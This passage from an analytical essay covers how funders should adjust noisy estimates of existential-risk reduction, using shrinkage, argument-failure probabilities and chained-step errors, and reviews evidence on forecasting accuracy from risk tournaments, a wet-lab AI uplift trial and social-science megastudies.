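The order does change if some estimates are more reliable than others. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, despite its lower score. He describes how the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles this by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

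The same thing happens to projects. Suppose ten of the twenty projects are well studied, with errors of 0.25 powers of ten, the other ten still have errors of 1, and the two groups are equally good on average. The correction factor is 0.8 for the well-studied projects and 0.2 for the others.

| Group of ten | Highest estimate (typical project = 1) | Likely true gain of that project |
|---|---|---|
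| Well studied | 7 | 4.9 |
| Little studied | 53 | 2.2 |

A funder who sorts by the raw estimates will usually choose the little-studied project, which is likely to be less than half as good. Little-studied projects also crowd the bottom of the list, but nobody funds those, so their low estimates don't offset the high ones. A fixed bar on raw scores has the same weakness. *Decision System Engineering* reports that such a bar admits too many members of the noisier group, and that the ones it admits are worse, while shrinking the scores first reverses the effect.

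A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries about overestimation in comparisons across causes, because people know much less about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. He cites Denrell and Liu, who showed in 2012 that the top performers are not the most impressive if extreme performance is a sign of unreliability.

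The curse can also affect the baseline risks that evaluators use to calculate survival gains. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, by the blogger titotal (2026), models how it might inflate the highest estimates in a ranking of threats to humanity. A reader objected that the model assumes that likely threats are almost absent and that nobody updates on evidence. The objection is good, because anyone who assumes that large risks hardly exist will conclude that large estimates are mistakes. But the effect is real, and a funder who picks a cause because it has the highest estimated risk should expect that estimate to be too high.

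### When the reasoning is wrong

Shrinkage deals with errors in the numbers, but the reasoning that produced the numbers may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it does. Let X be a catastrophe and A the case in which the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

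where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A risk report gives only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report.

Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that one in a thousand is a low rate of failure. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives depend on it. A particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory ran for five years on a safety analysis that had overlooked a basic problem: people could not be around to observe a planet that such an accident had destroyed,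 so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. (The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the analysis and still found the risk tiny.)

Estimates of survival gains get much less checking than collider safety does. Nuño Sempere's restatement of the Rethink Priorities default was wrong by a factor of about 80. For a project, the formula becomes

expected gain = G × P(A) + H × P(not A),

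where G is the stated gain and H is the project's average effect if the reasoning is wrong.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it. They replied that when a report gives an extremely low probability, practically any other value is higher. This reply does not carry over to survival gains, because H can be negative. Take a fellowship with a stated gain of 0.02 basis points and a 10% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If it would then do harm averaging 0.2 basis points, the expected gain is

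0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.002 basis points,

and the funder should reject it. If it would instead do 0.2 basis points of good by some route that nobody modelled, the expected gain is 0.038, almost double the stated figure. Either way, the unmodelled tenth matters more than the estimate. A project with a stated gain of 15 basis points would hardly notice an H of that size.

Harm is a serious possibility in this field. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and a study of how pathogens spread can help someone who wants to spread one. If a backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good, then under Laura Duffy's formula a project with a 55% chance of helping has a tenth of the expected gain it would have if it could not backfire. At 50%, the expected gain is zero. Two evaluators who agree on how much a project matters can therefore disagree about funding it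 because their estimates of its chance of helping differ by a few percentage points.

The correction in the twenty-project example cannot represent a project that lowers the odds of survival, because it expresses each gain as a power of ten, which is always positive. It can shrink a gain of 122 to 2.6 but never below zero. A funder therefore has to judge separately whether a project helps and how large its effect is.

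### Multiplied steps

Many estimates, like Duffy's, come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a plan. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the plan has a 3.1% chance. If the evaluator has overlooked a sixth step that is just as uncertain, the chance falls to 1.6%. But the project might also reach its goal by other routes. If the five-step plan is one of four independent routes, each with a 3.1% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 12%.

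Evaluators can also get the product wrong by treating the steps as independent. Suppose a plan needs a ministry to adopt it and a parliament to fund it, and each step seems to have a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 25%. But if parliament nearly always funds what the ministry adopts, the second step has perhaps a 90% chance once the first has succeeded, so the plan's chance is 45%.

Small errors at each step multiply over a long chain. An evaluator who thinks every step is twice as likely as it is will overestimate a five-step plan's chance of success by a factor of 32 and a ten-step plan's by a factor of about 1,000. If an evaluator is too pessimistic at every step, the project will drop down the list. So even if errors in both directions are equally common, the projects near the top will tend to be those whose evaluators overlooked necessary steps rather than other routes to success.

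The chance of an outright mistake also grows with each step. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in an analysis of whether the Brookhaven collider could turn the Earth into "strange matter". If each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far higher than the risk it estimated, below two in a billion per year. They prefer the structure of a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, which makes three arguments: any black holes would decay; even stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous; and even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail to undermine the conclusion, rather than just one step in a chain.

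### Several funders, one gain

A correct estimate for a project can still give a misleading figure for a grant. Suppose three funders each give $1 million to a treaty campaign that raises the odds of survival by half a basis point, and the campaign would collapse if any one of them withdrew. Each funder can truthfully say that its grant made the difference and report a cost of $2 million per basis point. But the campaign cost $3 million in total, or $6 million per basis point, and the funders have together claimed 1.5 basis points for a project that produced 0.5.

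The claims can also add up to less than the grants achieved together. If the campaign needed only $2 million, any one of the three funders could have kept its money without changing the outcome, so each grant looks worthless.

Organisations at different stages of the same work can double count too. A training program, an employer and a donor may each claim all 49 microdooms from one researcher's career. Projects that reduce the same risk can also double count. If two independent projects each remove 60% of a risk of 100 basis points, together they remove 84 basis points, but their separate estimates add up to 120.

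A funder deciding whether to give the last $1 million a project needs, with the other $2 million already certain, is right to count the project's full gain of half a basis point. But it is a mistake to rank that figure against projects whose evaluators divided the total gain by the total cost. A shared list should use each project's total cost and total gain, or divide the credit among funders by a rule that makes their shares add up to the total gain.

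### Whether to take the estimates literally

Karnofsky thought that proper corrections were usually too hard to calculate, and that donors should not act on rough estimates without them. He objected to multiplying guesses together and giving to whichever charity came out highest. For example, suppose a donor could either ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child or give the $1,000 to medical research that might, at a wild guess, save two lives. Taken literally, the guess favors the research. He also objected to the claim that charities working against human extinction must be the best because any imaginable probability of success is enough.

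His mathematical argument uses the same shrinkage formula, with a prior that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose somebody claims that an action has a value of X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is

X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, a donor should expect less as the claim gets larger. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common habit of subtracting a large percentage to be safe. If the claim is a million and the donor assumes a 99.99% chance that it is worthless, the action still seems to be worth 100, but by his formula it is worth about a millionth.

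The reversal depends on the error growing in proportion to the estimate, and on true values following a normal curve, which makes very large values practically impossible. It does not happen in the twenty-project example, where a higher estimate always gives a higher corrected value. There, a project estimated at a million times the typical gain would have a corrected value of about 16 times the typical gain.

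Toby Ord, replying to GiveWell, agreed that estimates need adjusting towards the average, just as somebody who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought normal and log-normal curves were wrong for cases with enormous stakes. Karnofsky pointed out that *Probing the Improbable* used a method he rejected. The paper says that even if there were a 90% chance that its own argument was badly flawed, a reader should still raise a risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million. Ord and Karnofsky therefore agreed on the principle of adjusting estimates but disagreed about how quickly very large values become unlikely.

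Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the expected cost of saving a life depends on how widely charities vary. He took a published estimate that a type of health program saves a life for $100, and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of charities of that type. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, a donor who knows nothing about a particular charity should expect to pay about $4,500 per life saved. If they span only a factor of ten, the figure is $260.

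Defenders of existential-risk charities replied that the case for these charities still holds after Bayesian adjustment, Karnofsky's name for this correction. They argued, among other things, that the adjustment can count the same doubts twice. An evaluator who thinks a result is too good to be true will often lower it before publishing, and a reader who then applies the full correction will lower it too far. The factor of 0.2 in the twenty-project example could also correct too much, because it assumes that the rater has not already been cautious.

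They mainly argued that only an extreme adjustment would bring existential-risk work below global health. A normal curve makes a value ten standard deviations above the average about 10²² times less likely than the average itself. Yet vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones, which a strict normal prior would have all but ruled out. They also cited an estimate that research on AI risk saves eight expected lives per dollar. They argued that, even counting only people alive today, this estimate would need less than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being right for the research to fall below international aid.

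That margin is much too generous. Eight lives per dollar is about $100,000 per basis point, far below any published price. At Sempere's median of $26.7 million, a basis point costs about 150 times less than the $4 billion needed to save as many lives through global health charities. At the $100 million that Linch was comfortable paying, it costs only 40 times less. An overstatement by a factor of 47, as in the twenty-project example, would wipe out that 40-fold advantage for a donor who counts only the present generation, though a donor who also counts future generations could tolerate a much larger error.

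Karnofsky agreed that Bayesian adjustment does not rule out existential-risk charities. He thought it defeats the case for those that rely on multiplying a huge payoff by a tiny probability and offer no strong argument that they can make a difference. His argument shows that a rough estimate deserves less weight than a well-founded one and that a very high number is not enough to justify a grant, while the reply shows that general skepticism is not enough to reject the whole field. Neither argument helps much if a funder has already decided to work on existential risk and is choosing among projects, because doubt that applies equally to all of them does not change their order.

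## Experiments on judging small probabilities and the effects of interventions

How much a funder should correct an estimate depends on how large the errors in such estimates are. Those errors can only be measured on questions with known answers, such as how many people die of each cause or whether a treatment worked in a trial. In experiments that use such questions, people often badly misjudge small probabilities and expect interventions to work better than they do. They are better at identifying which interventions work best, though the interventions tested had effects far larger than a basis point.

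### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions from its 2022 tournament. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that the graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

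The institute then gave the same people a list of about ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", beside the list | Factor between them |
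|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Suppose a project costs $10 million and removes a tenth of the total risk. If the baseline risk is 5%, it costs $200,000 per basis point of risk removed. If the baseline is 1 in 15 million, it costs $150 billion per basis point. The gap between these two figures is wider than the gap between the lowest and highest published cost estimates.

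The likely explanation is anchoring, in which people without a firm number in mind start from whatever numbers are in front of them and stay too close to those. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, while the institute's list went down to 1 in 10 million. The institute tested this by cutting the lowest probabilities from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one left.

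Karger suggests that these respondents may be very badly calibrated, or that they may be using the bottom of the list to say that they think the risk is very low. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, she told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. If people use numbers this way, their answers aren't estimates of probability, and a funder who uses them in a calculation won't get a meaningful result.

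The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show which answer is right. The percentage format could have raised the answers, and the list of examples could have lowered them, even though it gave respondents real probabilities to compare with. The answer of 1 in 15 million may be too low, since Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids alone is 15 times higher, but that doesn't make 5% right.

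The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. AI accounted for 40% of the total risk when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds, even though both estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. This is only one pair of medians, and the order of the two risks was certain in advance because extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Still, the result fits the idea that people's relative judgments are steadier than their absolute ones. A funder who uses the same format for every project may get a usable ranking even if the absolute estimates mean very little. If one rater answers in percentages and another in odds, the ranking could depend mostly on which rater assessed which project.

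By September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. They may be less easily swayed, since many had already thought about these risks. But framing does affect specialists' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two versions are logically equivalent, yet the researchers answered them differently on every prediction question.

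Reference events can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4. Karger said he didn't know whether the examples would help on average. There is also a record of deaths from stings, but none of AI-caused extinction. Karger suggested working up through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time, for which the record is less relevant.

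People also judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each pathway that leads to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Such a subset can pull down an average, especially on a logarithmic scale, but can barely move a median. The institute's figures are medians, so at least half of its respondents put extinction at 1 in 15 million or lower.

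### Large differences that people judge to be small

Anchoring on a single number would shift every estimate in the same direction. People also tend to squeeze estimates together, so that the rare looks too common relative to the common. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyzes a classic experiment and others like it, in which people estimated how many deaths each of 41 causes was responsible for. The true frequencies span five powers of ten. The paper fits the curve

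judged frequency = c × (true frequency)^b,

where b would be 1 if people got the ratios right. Across eleven sets of data, b ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, with a median of 0.48. At 0.48, people judge a cause of death that is 100 times as common as another to be only about nine times as common. The data are already averages over many people, so pooling more answers of the same kind would not remove the problem.

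A curve like this keeps the gains in the same order but can still move small, cheap projects up a ranking by cost per basis point, because evaluators know the costs and don't compress them. In the invented list of a treaty campaign, a vaccine stockpile and a research fellowship, the stockpile raises the odds of survival 200 times as much as the fellowship for 40 times the money, so it is five times as cost-effective. A rater with a b of 0.48 would judge the stockpile's gain to be only about 13 times the fellowship's, and would therefore rank the fellowship higher.

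It also affects how much a funder should shrink an estimate towards the average. With compression, the correction factor becomes

k = b × true variance ÷ (b² × true variance + error variance).

In the example with twenty projects and one noisy rater, k falls from 0.2 to 0.11, so the funder should shrink the estimates even more. If the random errors were tiny, k would be about 2, and the funder should instead stretch the estimates away from the average. Stretching makes sense only when the errors have a standard deviation below about 0.25 powers of ten, and a lone rater guessing at survival gains is unlikely to be that precise.

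Recalling how often people die of 41 different causes is harder than comparing two projects side by side, so *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* treats the random errors in these data as an upper limit on those in judgments people make relative to a belief they already hold. Compression might also be milder in such comparisons, but that needs testing.

Answers to the tournament questions show a similar pattern for time periods. The public's median for extinction through nuclear war was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, although the second period is more than three times as long. The superforecasters gave 0.001% by 2030 and 0.01% by 2050. Their answers increased with the length of the period, but this doesn't show that either figure is correct.

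People may be unable to tell probabilities apart below a certain size. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, asks whether forecasters can distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%. In the units that funders use, these are 10 microdooms and 0.01 microdooms. Claims about single careers and fellowships are often near the upper figure, so a rater who can't distinguish the two can't say whether such a project is worth funding.

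Morris adds that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. Asking people how much a project raises the odds of survival could therefore inflate their answers. The institute planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. By 2024 it had also collected forecasts from a few hundred people in a larger experiment on low probabilities. Karger said some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers, though he was not sure the result would hold.

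### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Forecasters rarely predict a difference between two probabilities that somebody then measures. They had a chance to in 2025, when Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial of whether large language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and minimal instructions. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three tasks used in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in human cells.

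*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people predicted before seeing the results. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two medians, which only roughly indicates the effect each group expected.

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
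| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the random resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran.

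The superforecasters were much closer than the virologists on both success rates, but they had little advantage in predicting the effect of the models, which corresponds to a project's survival gain. They expected the models to raise success by 8 percentage points and the virologists expected 10, but there was no rise. The virologists were closer in relative terms, because they expected the models to multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters expected them to double it. A good record at predicting levels may therefore be weaker evidence of skill at predicting what a project changes than a funder would hope.

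The trial was small. Its success rates correspond to about five successes in the group without language models and four in the group with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from the models, but it is evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate with the models had been the superforecasters' 16%, about 12 people should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been below 1%. The result applies only to models from mid-2025.

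The forecasters had also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results. Thirty kept the same estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

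The change was small, but it still came to 10 basis points of catastrophic risk, and many projects are supposed to reduce existential risk by less than one. An evaluator who estimated the risk before and after the trial, and treated the difference as the effect of a project carried out in between, would mostly be measuring the effect of the news on the estimates.

The forecasters who were right about the trial also didn't have a very different view of the danger. The 15 most accurate started at 0.18% and ended at 0.10%. When Parry and colleagues asked everyone to imagine a later trial in which language models raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak only roughly doubled, to 0.7%. That is reasonable, because a novice's skill is only one of several things an attacker would need. But it means people can agree on what a project achieves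 in the laboratory and still disagree a lot about how much risk it removes.

### Predicting which interventions work

Social scientists have tested predictions of effects on a much larger scale. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. The forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

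In an earlier experiment that was closer to ranking a list, economists gave online workers the same task under 15 treatments that differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. They also had 208 academic experts predict the results. The experts' average forecast was highly informative about which treatments had larger effects.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) seems to contradict these findings. It compares behavioral scientists' predictions with those of simple rules, such as assuming that behavioral interventions have no effect. The scientists were never consistently better than the rules and were often worse. They overestimated how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

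Both results can be true because one measures how well people rank the treatments and the other measures how far off their predictions are. Suppose three treatments raise some outcome by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a forecaster predicts 3, 6 and 9. The forecaster ranks the treatments perfectly but is wrong by 2, 4 and 6 points, while someone who predicts no effect for any of them is wrong by only 1, 2 and 3. Predicting no effect is more accurate whenever people overestimate every effect by more than a factor of two, but it doesn't help in choosing among treatments. The behavioral scientists' predictions were noisy as well as too high, so their ranking can't have been perfect either.

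If a funder exaggerates every project's effect by the same factor, the ranking is still correct. It is wrong only if the funder's estimates put projects in the wrong order. The social-science results suggest that exaggeration is nearly universal and that errors of order are moderate, at least when many forecasts are averaged. One person's ranking lacks that averaging, so its errors of order may be larger.

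Forecasters don't reliably lower their expectations when they get disappointing evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted the results of a field trial. The researchers told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. This made no difference to the forecasts, which were much too optimistic, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to the bad news. The forecasters of the Active Site trial did lower their predictions for future trials after seeing its full results.

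Question format affects forecasts of experimental results much less than it affected estimates of extinction risk. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied the reference values, the units, the size of the slider and whether people used a slider or typed their answer. Forecasts hardly changed, except that a slider with wider bounds produced higher ones. A plausible reason is that researchers have seen many treatment effects and know roughly how large they usually are, whereas nobody has a similar sense of the probability of extinction. In this respect, estimating how much a project raises the odds of survival is more like estimating extinction risk.

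The closest real counterpart to a ranked list of projects is a megastudy, which Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, define as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once on one large sample and measures the same outcome for each. They argue for megastudies because separate studies reveal surprisingly little about which approach works best. In the best-known example, 30 scientists from 15 universities designed programs to get people to exercise, according to *Megastudies*. The trial randomly assigned 61,293 members of a gym chain to one of 53 programs. The most effective program offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout and raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to the review of such studies in *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*.

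Even that 27% is probably too high, because it is the highest of 53 noisy measurements. If all 53 programs had worked equally well, the highest measurement would still have exceeded the true effect by about 2.3 standard errors. The gym researchers could check the result by testing the top program again, but a funder of existential-risk projects cannot repeat a project to measure its effect, and has no shared outcome like gym visits on which to compare a treaty with a vaccine.

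### How finely forecasters can divide the scale

One response to errors this large is to sort projects into "low", "medium" and "high" instead of giving numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how much accuracy such rounding loses. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. The table gives the median loss of accuracy.

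| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bins | 1% worse | 10% worse |
| Three bins ("low", "medium", "high") | 7% worse | 55% worse |
| Two bins | 22% worse | 142% worse |

Superforecasters lost far more accuracy than other forecasters when their forecasts were rounded, because their exact numbers contained more information. Practice, an hour of training in probability and working in a team were all associated with finer distinctions between probabilities. Education and skill with numbers made no measurable difference.

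The results for low probabilities are mixed. When Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast between 0% and 14% with the midpoint of that range, the superforecasters' median score got 32% worse. Across all forecasters, the median score improved by 0.5%, though the mean got 3.4% worse. So for many people, the difference between a 2% and a 12% forecast carried almost no information.

The study did not separately test probabilities below 1%, where nearly all survival gains lie. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bins, each about 9 percentage points (900 basis points) wide. The method was deliberately cautious, so superforecasters may be more precise than this, but they would have to be about a thousand times more precise to distinguish a project that adds one basis point from a project that adds two. The Brier score could not detect that skill, even with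 nearly a million forecasts. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average.

Rounding to the nearest power of ten still hurts good estimates more than bad ones. It adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 orders of magnitude. If a rater's errors already have a standard deviation of 1, rounding raises it by only 4%, to 1.04. For a well-studied project with a standard deviation of 0.25, rounding raises it by about half, to 0.38. A funder therefore loses little by writing "about 1 microdoom" for a guess of 2, but should keep the exact figure if someone has done the work to support it.

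## Track records of forecasters and grantmakers

If a funder cannot check an estimate of how much a project raises the odds of survival, they can still check the estimator's record on other questions. Forecasters have records on public questions, mostly about the next few years, and some grantmakers have scored their staff's predictions about grants. Those predictions were about outcomes such as hiring and renewals, and none was about a change in risk.

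### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Everyone estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions.

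In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

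Accuracy in forecasting extinction is hard to reward because nobody can collect a prize if the world ends, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses. The tournament's organizers set aside money for bonuses, to be paid in 2024 and 2030, based on accuracy on the short-run questions. On the long-run questions, participants gave their own views without payment and could then earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The organizers also offered cash prizes to participants whose comments their teammates found most useful.

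The table shows the final median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same |

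A project that removes a tenth of the extinction risk from AI raises the chance of survival by 30 basis points on the experts' figures and 3.8 on the superforecasters'. A nuclear project that removes the same share of its risk raises it by 5 and 0.7. The experts' gains are seven or eight times larger for both projects, but the two groups agree that the AI project gains five or six times as much as the nuclear one. They disagree more about how AI compares with asteroids, since the AI project gains 750 times as much as an equally effective asteroid project on the experts' figures and 95 times as much on the superforecasters'.

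Forecasters sometimes also disagree about which risk is larger. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results noticed that the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen. Toby Ord estimates that the pathogen risk is about 33 times the nuclear one. Some of the gap exists because Ord also counts existential catastrophes that leave survivors, but a funder comparing a biosecurity project with a nuclear one would get opposite answers from the two sources.

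Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied as experts, and research assistants decided who qualified. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they didn't think the risks were serious. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. If the least worried superforecasters and the most worried experts were underrepresented, the gap between all superforecasters and all experts is even wider than the one in the table.

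People who gave a high figure for one risk also tended to give high figures for the others. Karger says this could reflect a belief that the world is fragile in general, or simply how optimistic or pessimistic people are.

### Four months of discussion

The organizers hoped that debate would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters, and news about AI during those months may have changed some minds.

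Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when any embarrassing feedback is decades away. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

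The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak evidence that the low estimates are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so when most answers are low, those who give low answers will predict the rest fairly well even if their own estimates are wrong.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast, and said he often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another said he had never had a good mind-changing conversation in a comment thread. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and others childish. But the format can't fully explain the lack of agreement, because a later, more intensive project that covered only AI had a similar result.

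### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

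Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
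| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

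The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate technology. One fast trend in AI could have produced the results on all four AI questions, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single question favors the experts by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favor them by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the questions are independent.

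Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in a later survey was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Coefficient Giving found no overall bias in either direction in a Metaculus forecasting tournament on AI progress.

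The tournament's participants beat a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

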